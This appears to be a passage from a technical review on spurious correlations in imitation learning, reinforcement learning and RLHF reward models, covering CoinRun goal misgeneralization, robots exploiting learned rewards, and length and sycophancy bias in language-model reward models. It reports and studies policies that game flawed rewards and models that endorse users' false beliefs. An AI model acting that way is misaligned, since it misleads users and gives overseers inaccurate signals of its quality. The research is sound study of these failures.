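The Atari results are direct evidence that regularization can remove useful features. Cutout lowered the cloned policy's score from 5.7 to 1.0 in Breakout and from 241.4 to 119.6 in Enduro. When Park and colleagues froze the encoder, adding dropout raised the Pong score from 3.6 to 10.4 but reduced Enduro from 154.6 to 57.1 and PrivateEye from 2,255.8 to 390.2. OREO, whose encoder could adapt, did well on all three games. The damage therefore depends on what the mask hides and whether the network can compensate, which a single drop probability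 for every game can't account for.

De Haan and colleagues' dropout baseline suggests that regularization is also limited when the nuisance feature becomes visible again in use, as it does with OREO. They trained a network under random masks of its input features, then ran it with every feature visible. This helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but significantly less than running the same kind of network with a mask chosen by trial in the environment. Of the three Atari games, it improved performance only in UpNDown.

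Adding too much variety to the training data can also do harm. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* mixed real robot demonstrations with synthetic videos that changed the background and lighting. Robustness did not rise steadily with the share of synthetic data, and too much of it could dilute what the policy learned from the real demonstrations. With a tuned mixture, success under new conditions improved by over 54%.

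The regularization also has to be set to the right strength, which could not be found from the expert's recordings for either dropout or PALR. In the robot experiment, the mixture was chosen before training from the statistics of image features, which avoided trial runs. That measure predicted how stable the trained policy's actions would be, but it doesn't show whether the policy still responds to the background.

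## Does the same limit hold for policies trained on rewards or human preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the rewards its actions earn instead of copying an expert. It therefore practises in the situations its own mistakes create, which removes one weakness of cloning, but nuisance features can still mislead it. If heading for the goal and heading for the goal's usual place earn the same reward in every training level, the reward distinguishes the two no better than an expert's recorded actions would.

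### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring overfitting. A character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles and monsters, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on some and be tested on others.

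After training on 500 levels, the agent solved 99.16% of those levels and 80.25% of new ones. Weight decay, dropout and a form of Cutout that paints coloured rectangles over the image all improved results on new levels, though dropout helped less than weight decay. Combining weight decay, Cutout and batch normalization was only slightly better than using one alone. Training on 16,000 levels without any of these methods nearly closed the gap, and the agent solved 98.04% of the training levels and 97.77% of new ones.

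Other early studies also found that uniform regularizers help, within limits. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) found that dropout and L2 regularization helped an Atari agent learn features that carried over to altered versions of a game. But *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) found that adding dropout to weight decay and image augmentation made CoinRun agents clearly worse.

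In all these CoinRun tests, the coin was at the far right in the new levels too, so the tests show whether an agent can handle unfamiliar obstacles but can't show whether it is heading for the coin or just going right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

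The researchers also varied the coin and the end wall separately. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave high values near the end of a level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

Measuring only the success rate would have missed much of this problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels because the coin often lay on its route. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent could have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava more often.

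Langosco and colleagues list no weight decay, dropout or augmentation among their settings, so their experiment doesn't show what a regularizer would have done. But "go right" and "get the coin" fit the training levels equally well, just as a brake light and a pedestrian predict braking equally well when they appear in exactly the same frames. A penalty would therefore favour the coin only by luck.

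Changing the levels worked far better. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. These levels provide surprisingly little evidence against ignoring the coin. If an agent that ignores it still hits it in about 55% of them, the agent loses only 0.9% of the total reward. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 different counterexamples, which the agent met repeatedly during training.

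The amount of variation needed in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins placed anywhere. In the same paper, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They had to enlarge the region containing the cheese considerably before the agent stopped using the cheese's location as a guide.

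### Making counterexamples by swapping

Someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters before they would think to move it. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to create counterexamples without knowing in advance which feature matters. In one of their driving tasks, traffic is heavy by day and light at night during training, but this pattern does not hold in the test.

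Their method, RSC-SAC, picks one variable i of a recorded state s at random and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state s′. It chooses the s′ that maximizes

(sᵢ − s′ᵢ)² / Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sⱼ − s′ⱼ)²

so the two states differ as much as possible in the chosen variable and as little as possible in the rest. A daytime state might thus receive the traffic density of a similar night-time state. A learned model then predicts the reward and the next state, under a penalty that favours using few inputs. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered experience.

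Ding and colleagues tested it on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. The table shows average rewards across the tasks, calculated from their results and scaled so that 1 is the reward of the unmodified learning algorithm (SAC) under training conditions.

| Method | Training conditions | Correlation changed |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| SAC with Gaussian noise on the state | 0.92 | 0.31 |
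| SAC with uniform noise on the state | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Policies trained with random noise, applied by the same rule to every variable, did slightly worse than policies with no protection. RSC-SAC removed about nine tenths of the loss in performance. Its weakest results were 0.61 on opening a door and 0.77 on stacking blocks.

They also tried an L1 penalty on the first layer of SAC's networks, which pushes weights to exactly zero. It helped when the nuisance variable was irrelevant to the task, but not when both correlated variables mattered, as with the positions of a door and its handle. The policy needs both positions, so dropping an input can't fix the error, which comes from relying on the two always being correlated.

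The swapping sometimes breaks a real causal link, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, and performance fell in all conditions when more than 80% of the data was altered. It also needs a state that already consists of separate variables. Ding and colleagues tested it only on short lists of measurements, so it has not yet been shown to work for policies that take pixels as input.

### When the reward itself is learned

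Many tasks have no score to maximize. Engineers then show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers behaviour B to behaviour A at

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the learned reward. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn as much of r as possible. A nuisance feature can now enter one step earlier, in the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion".

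In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied spurious correlations in learned rewards, using simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They generated 52,326 comparisons from the true reward, trained reward models on them, and then trained policies with those models. The reward models had weight decay, with its strength chosen by performance on held-out comparisons.

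| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These results came from the learned reward rather than from a failure of reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, yet the learned reward gave this bad policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4. Fast arm movements had slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the reward model had learned a small positive weight on speed.

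A small weight on a spurious feature does more harm when a policy is trained on a reward model than it would in a cloned policy. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 per unit of speed, and speeds in its training comparisons range from 0 to 5. Speed then changes the reward by at most 0.05, which rarely affects which behaviour scores higher. But a policy that learns to spin at a speed of 500 gets 5 extra points of reward. Training on the reward pushes the policy towards whatever the model overrates, including behaviour outside the model's training data.

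Tien and colleagues removed the variables that had no influence on the true reward, which amounts to a perfectly targeted regularizer. This generally helped, drastically so in the reaching task. It did not help in the feeding task, because the reward model had misused a variable that does influence the true reward, and removing irrelevant variables cannot correct that. In most of the recorded data, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

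Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in the feeding task, but only from zero to 1.3% in the scratching task. Held-out accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy performance. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

### Length and agreement in language models

Chatbot developers use the same two steps under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy is the language model, its observation is the prompt, and its action is the answer. Two features of answers have attracted most of the attention: length, because raters tend to prefer longer answers, and sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief.

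A longer answer can contain more of what the user needs, so length isn't purely a nuisance feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content, and that the reward of an uncorrected model levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens (word fragments). A regularizer that removes all effect of length may therefore also remove some quality.

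### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) targets length by giving the reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Training proceeds on their sum, with the ordinary preference loss

−log σ( r_Q(w) + r_L(w) − r_Q(l) − r_L(l) )

where w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one and σ the logistic function. Since the sum has to predict the raters' choices, the model can still use length, as long as it does so through r_L. A second term sorts the information between the outputs:

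|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing this term pushes the quality output towards zero correlation with length and the length output towards perfect correlation with it. A third term pushes the two sets of output weights towards being orthogonal. After training, the developers discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone.

The test data came from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations rated by people, who preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

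| Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of reward with length (Kendall) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when raters preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer answer | 78% | 73% |

The correlation shows no remaining length bias in ODIN, but the accuracies do. When raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still ranked the longer one higher more than half the time. A model with the same overall accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated to length would prefer the longer answer in about 56% of pairs. ODIN reduced the excess over that figure from about 22 percentage points to 17, so by this measure more than three quarters of the bias remains.

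The two measures can disagree because ODIN's penalty uses the correlation between reward and length across answers to many prompts, calculated separately for preferred and rejected answers, while the accuracies compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still be higher for the longer answer within each pair.

For answers of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on ODIN's reward beat those trained on an ordinary reward at equal average length, with GPT-4 as the judge. Eight students who rated answers of similar length also preferred those from the ODIN-trained policies. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token from an ordinary reward also improved the policies, but by less.

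### Bottlenecks and independence

*InfoRM* (2024) applies an information bottleneck to the reward model, with no label saying which feature is the nuisance. The model turns an answer x into a random internal summary S and predicts the reward from S. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a later version, maximizes

log σ( r(w) − r(l) ) − β Σ KL( p(S | x) ‖ ψ(S) )

where the sum covers both answers in a pair and ψ is a fixed distribution. As in the bottleneck that Wen and colleagues used against copying, the second term penalizes all information in S, so the model keeps only what helps enough in predicting preferences.

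The bottleneck can remove incidental details of wording, but length helps predict preferences. In the OpenAssistant data, the rule "prefer the longer answer" is right 66% of the time. Length also takes little capacity to keep, since it can be expressed as a single number, so training with a bottleneck does not favor discarding it. Compression failed to remove the digit from Atari screens for the same reason. *InfoRM* also uses the compact summaries to detect when a policy has begun to exploit the reward model, which may be useful even where the bias survives.

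*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the ideal that a reward should stay the same if only a nuisance feature, such as length, changes. Testing this directly would take pairs of answers that differ only in length, and it is hard to say what the 50-token version of a given 100-token answer would be. The method therefore enforces a weaker condition, that the learned representation is statistically independent of the nuisance feature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* states that this condition is necessary for the ideal but not sufficient.

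For example, let z be the length of an answer and v another feature that equals z plus some independent noise e, such as a suitably scaled count of sentences. The reward r = z − v equals −e, so in the data it is independent of length. A penalty on the dependence between reward and length would therefore be zero. Yet a policy that lengthens its answers while keeping v fixed raises its reward by one unit for every unit of length. Training a policy on this reward would encourage it to make that change, which would weaken the correlation between z and v.

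### Newer results

*One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that these corrections don't always carry over to new data. It used a probe for length to adjust the scores of existing reward models, then tested them on RewardBench 2, which wasn't part of the data used for the correction. For one 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI, the correction made the bias worse, raising the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.369 to 0.441. It made no significant difference for two Skywork models of the same size. Those models had already been through training meant to remove length bias, but their correlations before the correction were still 0.267 and 0.296. Some of the remaining correlation may be there because longer answers were better, and correlation alone can't separate that from bias.

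The central claim of *Reward Bias Substitution* is that correcting one bias can also strengthen another. It cites Beigi and colleagues, who found that a policy trained to exploit only length or only sycophancy also came to show more of the other. But length and sycophancy don't always increase together. The paper also cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic but made its answers shorter (734 characters versus 877).

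*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a related problem in reducing sycophancy. It argues that a single score often rates a sycophantic answer and a correct one about equally, which gives the policy nothing to learn from, and it therefore splits the reward into several components. The new reward could be exploited with very short answers, so the method also needed a correction for length, a rule that gives zero reward to any answer under 60 words.

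*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) attempts a more general solution. It splits the reward model's representation into a causal part, which predicts preferences, and a non-causal part, from which an adversary removes anything that predicts them. Because length predicts preferences, the adversary would remove it from the non-causal part, but this would not by itself keep length out of the causal part. The method also makes the causal part as small as possible, but this is the same bottleneck idea as before.

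A better test of a reward model is to change the answers it scores. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) checks reward models for spurious correlations by rewriting answers to be longer or more sycophantic. This comes close to changing the digit on an Atari screen by hand, although a rewrite can alter more than the intended feature. The strength of the paper's regularizer also needed careful tuning, and the best value for a 9-billion-parameter model was twice that for a 2-billion-parameter model.

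### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Nearly all RLHF training includes another regularizer, which acts on the policy and leaves the reward model alone. It penalizes the policy π for departing from a reference model π_ref, usually the language model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where y is an answer drawn from π and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. This β has nothing to do with the one in *InfoRM*.

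The best policy has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. The optimal policy therefore weights the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β).

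Suppose the reward is r = q + cL, where q is true quality, L is length in tokens and c is the undeserved reward per token. Under the reference model, let q and L be independent and normally distributed, with variances τ² and σ². Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential shifts its mean but doesn't change its variance, so mean length rises by cσ²/β and mean quality by τ²/β.

With c = 0.001, σ = 100 and τ = 0.2, the shifts are as follows.

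| β | Extra length (tokens) | Gain in quality | Extra tokens per unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.40 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.20 | 250 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.04 | 250 |

The last column, cσ²/τ², doesn't depend on β because the penalty shrinks the extra length and the improvement in quality by the same factor. Ridge regression on whitened inputs similarly shrank both steering weights without changing their ratio. Raising β until the extra length is negligible therefore also removes nearly all the improvement in quality. Halving c halves the extra length at every β without reducing quality, so even an imperfect regularizer for the reward model is useful.

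Other ways of limiting optimization have the same effect in this example. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the chosen answer is on average 79 tokens longer and 0.32 units better in quality, which is again 250 tokens per unit of quality. A smaller N reduces both the added length and the improvement in quality.

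In practice, answer lengths are not normally distributed, longer answers are often better, and a reward model's error is rarely a fixed amount per token. The main prediction still fits the tuning experiments reported in *ODIN*. A larger β prevented excessive growth in length, but the policy stayed closer to its starting point and its win score fell. The penalty also can't correct a bias that the reference model already has, because it applies to every departure from that model, including a departure towards shorter or more honest answers.

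Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their robots to keep the policy near the situations in the reward model's training data. They estimated the distance with a second network that learned to distinguish those situations from the ones the policy encountered. Performance got worse, and they concluded that the policy had found ways to exploit the second network as well.

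## What can remove the reliance that regularization leaves?

When the demonstrations can't separate a cause from a nuisance feature, the evidence has to come from outside them. An engineer can run the policy and see how well it does, ask the expert about new situations, or change the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues tried the first two, starting from a policy trained with random masking.

### One policy for every mask

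If an observation has n features, any subset of them could be the causes, which gives 2ⁿ candidates. Training a separate policy for each would be hopeless for large n, so de Haan and colleagues train one network f for all of them. For each training example they draw a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones in which every combination is equally likely, and minimize

E_G[ ℓ( f(o ⊙ G, G), a ) ]

where o is the observation, a the expert's action and ℓ the cloning loss. The network also receives the mask itself, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value happens to be zero. After training, fixing G turns the network into a policy that uses only the chosen features.

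The steering example has four masks, and a flexible enough network would learn the best answer for each. Once the dial fails, the error is 1.61 with both inputs visible, 1.91 with only the dial, 1.00 with neither and 0.50 with only the camera. Four test drives would be enough to pick the camera-only mask, whereas training error is lowest with both inputs visible.

The dropout baseline in these experiments is the same kind of network run with every feature visible. A network that fitted each mask perfectly would behave like a plain clone when run this way. Comparing this baseline with the best mask therefore measures the benefit of knowing which features to hide.

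The comparison is fairest when there are few features. MountainCar has three, so one training mask in eight leaves them all visible. The Pong policies used 30, so only about one mask in a billion does. The baseline in Pong therefore had to act with every feature visible, which it had almost never done in training. Ordinary dropout reduces this mismatch by rescaling the surviving features. The loss above omits that step, so the baseline probably understates how well dropout can work on images.

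### Finding the mask by trial

The search gives each feature a weight, starting at zero. In each round it draws a mask with probability proportional to exp(Σ wᵢGᵢ), runs the policy with that mask for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on all the masks and rewards so far then updates the weights. The final mask keeps the features with positive weights.

Suppose a policy scores 100 with only the cause visible, 40 with both features, 20 with only the nuisance feature and 10 with neither. Showing the cause adds 90 points when the nuisance feature is hidden and 20 when it is visible, an average of 55. Showing the nuisance feature adds 10 points when the cause is hidden and subtracts 60 when it is visible, an average of −25, so the regression keeps the cause and drops the nuisance feature. With 30 features, it estimates 30 weights rather than testing a billion masks.

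In the confounded versions of MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct mask within tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues also tried training more often on masks that fit the demonstrations well. This helped in the early episodes on MountainCar but made little difference otherwise, so nearly all the benefit came from running the policy rather than from further analysis of the demonstrations.

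Images don't come with a list of features to mask, so for the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues trained an autoencoder and used the numbers it produces for each frame as features, 30 for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The search improved on the confounded policy in all three games, while the dropout baseline helped only in UpNDown. In Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a policy trained on autoencoder features of screens without the digit.

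That reference policy is weaker than an ordinary clone, because relying on the autoencoder's features itself lowers performance somewhat. The search removed the harm the digit did in those two games, but it couldn't restore what the compression had lost.

De Haan and colleagues also checked what the search had found in Pong by replacing the features it had marked as nuisance with random values and redrawing the frame. The digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed the same. This is better evidence than an attention map because it shows what the discarded features encode.

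The method needs an environment that returns a score, and it can identify bad masks only by running policies that use them. This is harmless in Pong, but testing a driving policy with the mask "dashboard only" would require a simulator or an empty road.

### Asking the expert

The same search can use the expert's answers in place of rewards. De Haan and colleagues run the mixture of masked policies, find the situations where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. They then score each mask by how well its policy agrees with the answers. In the brake light example, the most useful frame to ask about has a pedestrian in the road and the light off. A policy whose mask keeps only the road will brake and one whose mask keeps only the light will not, so one answer from the expert is enough to choose between them.

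In DAgger, the algorithm of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, the policy runs, the expert labels the situations it gets into, and the policy trains again with those labels added to its dataset. DAgger needs no separate features or mask, and it can correct mistakes that have nothing to do with nuisance features. But it can require many expert queries. On the confounded tasks, de Haan and colleagues found that it took hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach rewards similar to those of their own method. Their own test with MountainCar's features used 20 queries.

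The brake recording shows why so many labels can be necessary. In an hour of it, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on 120 of 36,000 frames, or 0.33%. Suppose a car that follows this rule drives for another minute and the expert labels all 600 frames. About 30 of them require braking with the light off. The rule is now wrong on 150 of 36,600 frames, or 0.41%, so training favors it almost as strongly as before. A further hour of such driving would raise the figure to 2.7%, but the expert would have to label another 36,000 frames.

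Expert queries closed only part of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper, where trial runs reached better final rewards, and they were ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to scoring policies by their agreement with the expert, which is an imperfect proxy for reward. A Pong policy can agree with the expert in nearly every frame and still miss the ball because it differs in the few frames that matter.

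### A weaker result in reproduction

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports a much less favourable test of the mask search. Park and colleagues gave their reproduction of the search 100 episodes of interaction in each of six confounded Atari games. The search's scores rose slightly, but OREO still did better in most of the games without any interaction. Park and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning separate features from images.

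The explanation is plausible, since a mask can switch off the digit only if some features encode the digit and nothing else. Even in MountainCar, mixing the three features by rotation lowered the reward the search reached, most of all with expert queries. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct Atari frames does little to make it encode the digit separately from the paddles.

The reproduction also differed from the original because the published code covered only MountainCar, so Park and colleagues rebuilt the image version. With features from the autoencoder alone, their policy predicted the expert's actions no better than chance. They fixed this by also training the autoencoder to predict the actions. That could have made it worse at separating the digit from the causes, because both predict the action and storing them separately doesn't improve the prediction.

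Scores on the unmodified games suggest a further problem. On ordinary Pong, which has no digit to rely on, the reproduced policy scored −19.8 before any search, compared with 3.7 for plain cloning and −21 for losing every point. Either the features had lost essential information, such as the position of the small ball, or the network couldn't perform well with all of its features at once. Hiding a digit would not have restored any lost information.

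The two papers' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. De Haan and colleagues compared policies that share an autoencoder and showed that the right mask removes most of the digit's harm. Park and colleagues compared that whole system with OREO, whose encoder keeps learning from the expert's actions, and found OREO more useful. Only the mask search identifies the nuisance feature, but OREO has much better features. OREO's codes would be natural units for a mask search, but Park and colleagues didn't combine the two methods.

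Park and colleagues combined OREO with DRIL, which trains several clones and then rewards a policy for staying in situations where the clones agree. DRIL learned faster when they used OREO to train its clones and starting policy, so they conclude that causal confusion can affect methods of this kind too. But a better starting policy would also speed up learning. On Hopper, de Haan and colleagues found no significant difference between GAIL's learning curves with and without the nuisance feature, though GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match what the mask search achieved in tens of episodes.

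### The mask search on a robot

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mask search to a newer kind of policy, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of actions at once. In their simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and passes it to a second arm. Six other cubes always lay in the same places during training, and Chen and colleagues removed them for the test.

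In the training scene, plain ACT completed 89% of transfers and the modified version, Causal-ACT, completed 96%. The table gives the success rates with the six cubes removed, averaged over three training runs with 50 test episodes each.

| Training | Mask in use | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ACT | None | 23% |
| Random masks | All features visible | 2% |
| Random masks | A random mask | 48% |
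| Random masks | The mask found by search | 82% |
| ACT, six extra cubes with varied places and colours | None | 34% |
| ACT, one to six extra cubes, each number equally likely | None | 91% |

Training under random masks and acting under another random mask doubled the success rate, with no knowledge of which features matter. Choosing the mask added another 34 percentage points. The 2% success rate with every feature visible is weak evidence about dropout in general. The policy has 153,600 image features, and a random mask almost always leaves very close to half of them visible, so a full view was far outside its training.

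When the cubes disappeared, the rate of completed transfers fell by 66 percentage points for plain ACT and 14 for Causal-ACT, so by this measure the search removed about four fifths of the damage. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often the arm touched the red cube at all. That rate fell from 99% to 87% for plain ACT and from 96% to 88% for Causal-ACT. The search helped the robot lift the cube and pass it on, but made little difference to whether the robot found it.

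Relying on the Atari digit does harm as soon as the policy acts for itself, but plain ACT does well as long as the six cubes stay in place. Trial episodes in the training scene would therefore give the search little evidence that hiding the cubes helps. Trial episodes in the test scene would give strong evidence, but they would also give the search experience of the test condition that plain ACT lacked.

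Chen and colleagues argue that their approach doesn't need separated features, and prove that the function from causes to action remains identifiable even if the features influence one another. The proof doesn't cover a single feature that combines a cause and a nuisance feature, which is what hurt the search in the rotated MountainCar. They acknowledge that 2^153,600 masks are too many to explore. Even estimating one weight per feature would take at least 153,600 episodes, which at eight seconds each is two weeks of continuous running. The selected mask is therefore better understood as one that works than as the true set of causes.

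Varying the number of extra cubes in the demonstrations did better than the mask search, although no demonstration was free of them. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels worked the same way. Varying the cubes requires new demonstrations and someone who suspects that the cubes are a problem. The mask search uses the original demonstrations, but training takes 65 minutes instead of 55, and the search also needs trial episodes.

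### Removing the demonstrations that cause failure

A set of demonstrations may already contain the necessary exceptions, but too few of them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, delete demonstrations until the exceptions count for more. They run the trained policy, mark each run τ with R = 1 for success or −1 for failure, and score every demonstration ξ by

Ψ(ξ) = average over runs of (R(τ)/H) · Σ Σ I( (s′, a′), (s, a) )

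Here H is the number of steps in a run, and the sums cover every step (s′, a′) of the run and every step (s, a) of the demonstration. The influence function I estimates, without retraining, how much the policy's log-probability of taking a′ in situation s′ would rise if training gave more weight to the demonstrated step (s, a). A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a negative score.

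One of their tests on a real robot arm had a planted spurious correlation. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion mostly appeared with its own background colour. Every test trial used the white background, which had mostly appeared with the horizontal pull. The original policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally when another book lay on top, and that book fell. After deletion and retraining, success rose to 84%. With 25 trials for each policy, the 95% confidence interval for the 40-point gain is roughly 16 to 64 points.

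Two simpler filters failed on this task. The first used a classifier trained to distinguish situations in failed runs from those in successful runs. It singled out the stacked book, which distinguished the failures, whereas the white background was present in every run. The second kept the demonstrations with the most predictable movements, which favoured the horizontal-pull examples that caused the problem. When Agia and colleagues added a similar quality score to their own method, it also lost nearly all of its gain.

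Deleting demonstrations can remove a correlation on one background and leave it on another. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 60 demonstrations of each motion, with 48 horizontal and 12 vertical pulls on a white background and the reverse on a dark one. Deleting 36 of the horizontal pulls on white leaves 12 of each, so white no longer predicts the motion. On the dark background, the correlation is as strong as before. Trials on white alone can't reveal the harm this remaining correlation does, and the test did not include other backgrounds. If all 60 demonstrations on white had been horizontal, deletion could not have given the policy a vertical pull on white to learn from.

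The method needs a record of successes and failures, but not rewards for individual steps or a label for the nuisance feature. On the real robot, 25 runs per task were enough. Scoring the demonstrations takes about as much computing as training the policy, and the user has to decide how many to delete. Deletion is risky when data are scarce. On one simulated task where every demonstration seemed useful, removing almost any of them made the policy worse.

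Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model that follows instructions, on data they had filtered using small single-task policies. The filtering improved π0's success on a rope-tying task and a box-moving task. They infer that large-scale pretraining doesn't by itself let a model ignore poor or brittle demonstrations.

### Changing the scene around the robot

Large robot models can learn shortcuts despite having so much training data, because a large dataset is often a collection of smaller ones. If one laboratory records only drawers on a wooden table and another only cups on a white one, a model can identify the task from the table alone. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* cites Xing and colleagues (2025) for the point that such fragmentation encourages shortcut learning, and its own experiments show that the effect can be severe.

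Its remedy is to generate the missing combinations. An image editor changes the first frame of a recording following a written prompt, for example by replacing the background or changing the lighting to dusk. A video generator then applies the change to the whole recording and all camera views, while an edge map of the original keeps the robot's movements the same. The recorded actions therefore remain valid, and each motion now appears in many scenes.

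The table compares policies trained only on real recordings with policies trained on the chosen mixture of real and synthetic recordings. Each figure is the percentage of successes in 20 trials on a real two-armed robot.

| Policy and task | Training data | Original scene | New lighting | New objects nearby | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, picking up a toy | Real | 40 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
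| π0, picking up a toy | Mixed | 70 | 70 | 65 | 85 | 85 |
| π0, folding clothes | Real | 60 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| π0, folding clothes | Mixed | 80 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Diffusion policy, picking up a toy | Real | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion policy, picking up a toy | Mixed | 70 | 75 | 70 | 85 | 85 |

Pretraining gave π0 some protection against new lighting and objects, but almost none against a new background. With the mixed data, both policies did at least as well in front of new backgrounds as in the original scene, though with 20 trials a loss of 10 or 15 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The remaining failures, between 15% and 35% of trials, also occur in the original scene, so they probably have causes other than the background.

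The policies trained on mixed data also saw more recordings in total, which may explain why they improved in the original scene. In a separate test on recorded cloth-folding, training on equal amounts of real and synthetic data reduced the error in predicting actions from 0.0700 to 0.0010 in changed scenes but raised it from 0.0021 to 0.0036 in familiar ones.

The evidence for the rule for choosing the mixture of real and synthetic recordings is weaker than the evidence for using synthetic data at all. The rule projects the image features onto the direction in which they vary most, then divides the absolute value of their mean by their standard deviation. A higher ratio is supposed to predict a more robust policy, but across the six mixtures in the published table, the correlation between the ratio and the robustness score is only 0.14. It rises to 0.62 when the dataset with no synthetic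 recordings is left out. Robustness drops sharply at three synthetic recordings per real one and recovers at four, which could also be the result of a single bad training run.

Fine-tuning π0 took about 50 hours on eight H100 processors for each mixture, and training the diffusion policy took about 80 hours on sixteen. These times exclude generating the videos. The generator can also leave artefacts that become new spurious correlations. The synthetic videos change the background, which can stop a policy from relying on the table, but they preserve the robot's movements exactly. Each action is therefore as strongly correlated with the previous one as in the original videos, so training on the new videos does not discourage the policy from copying its own last action.
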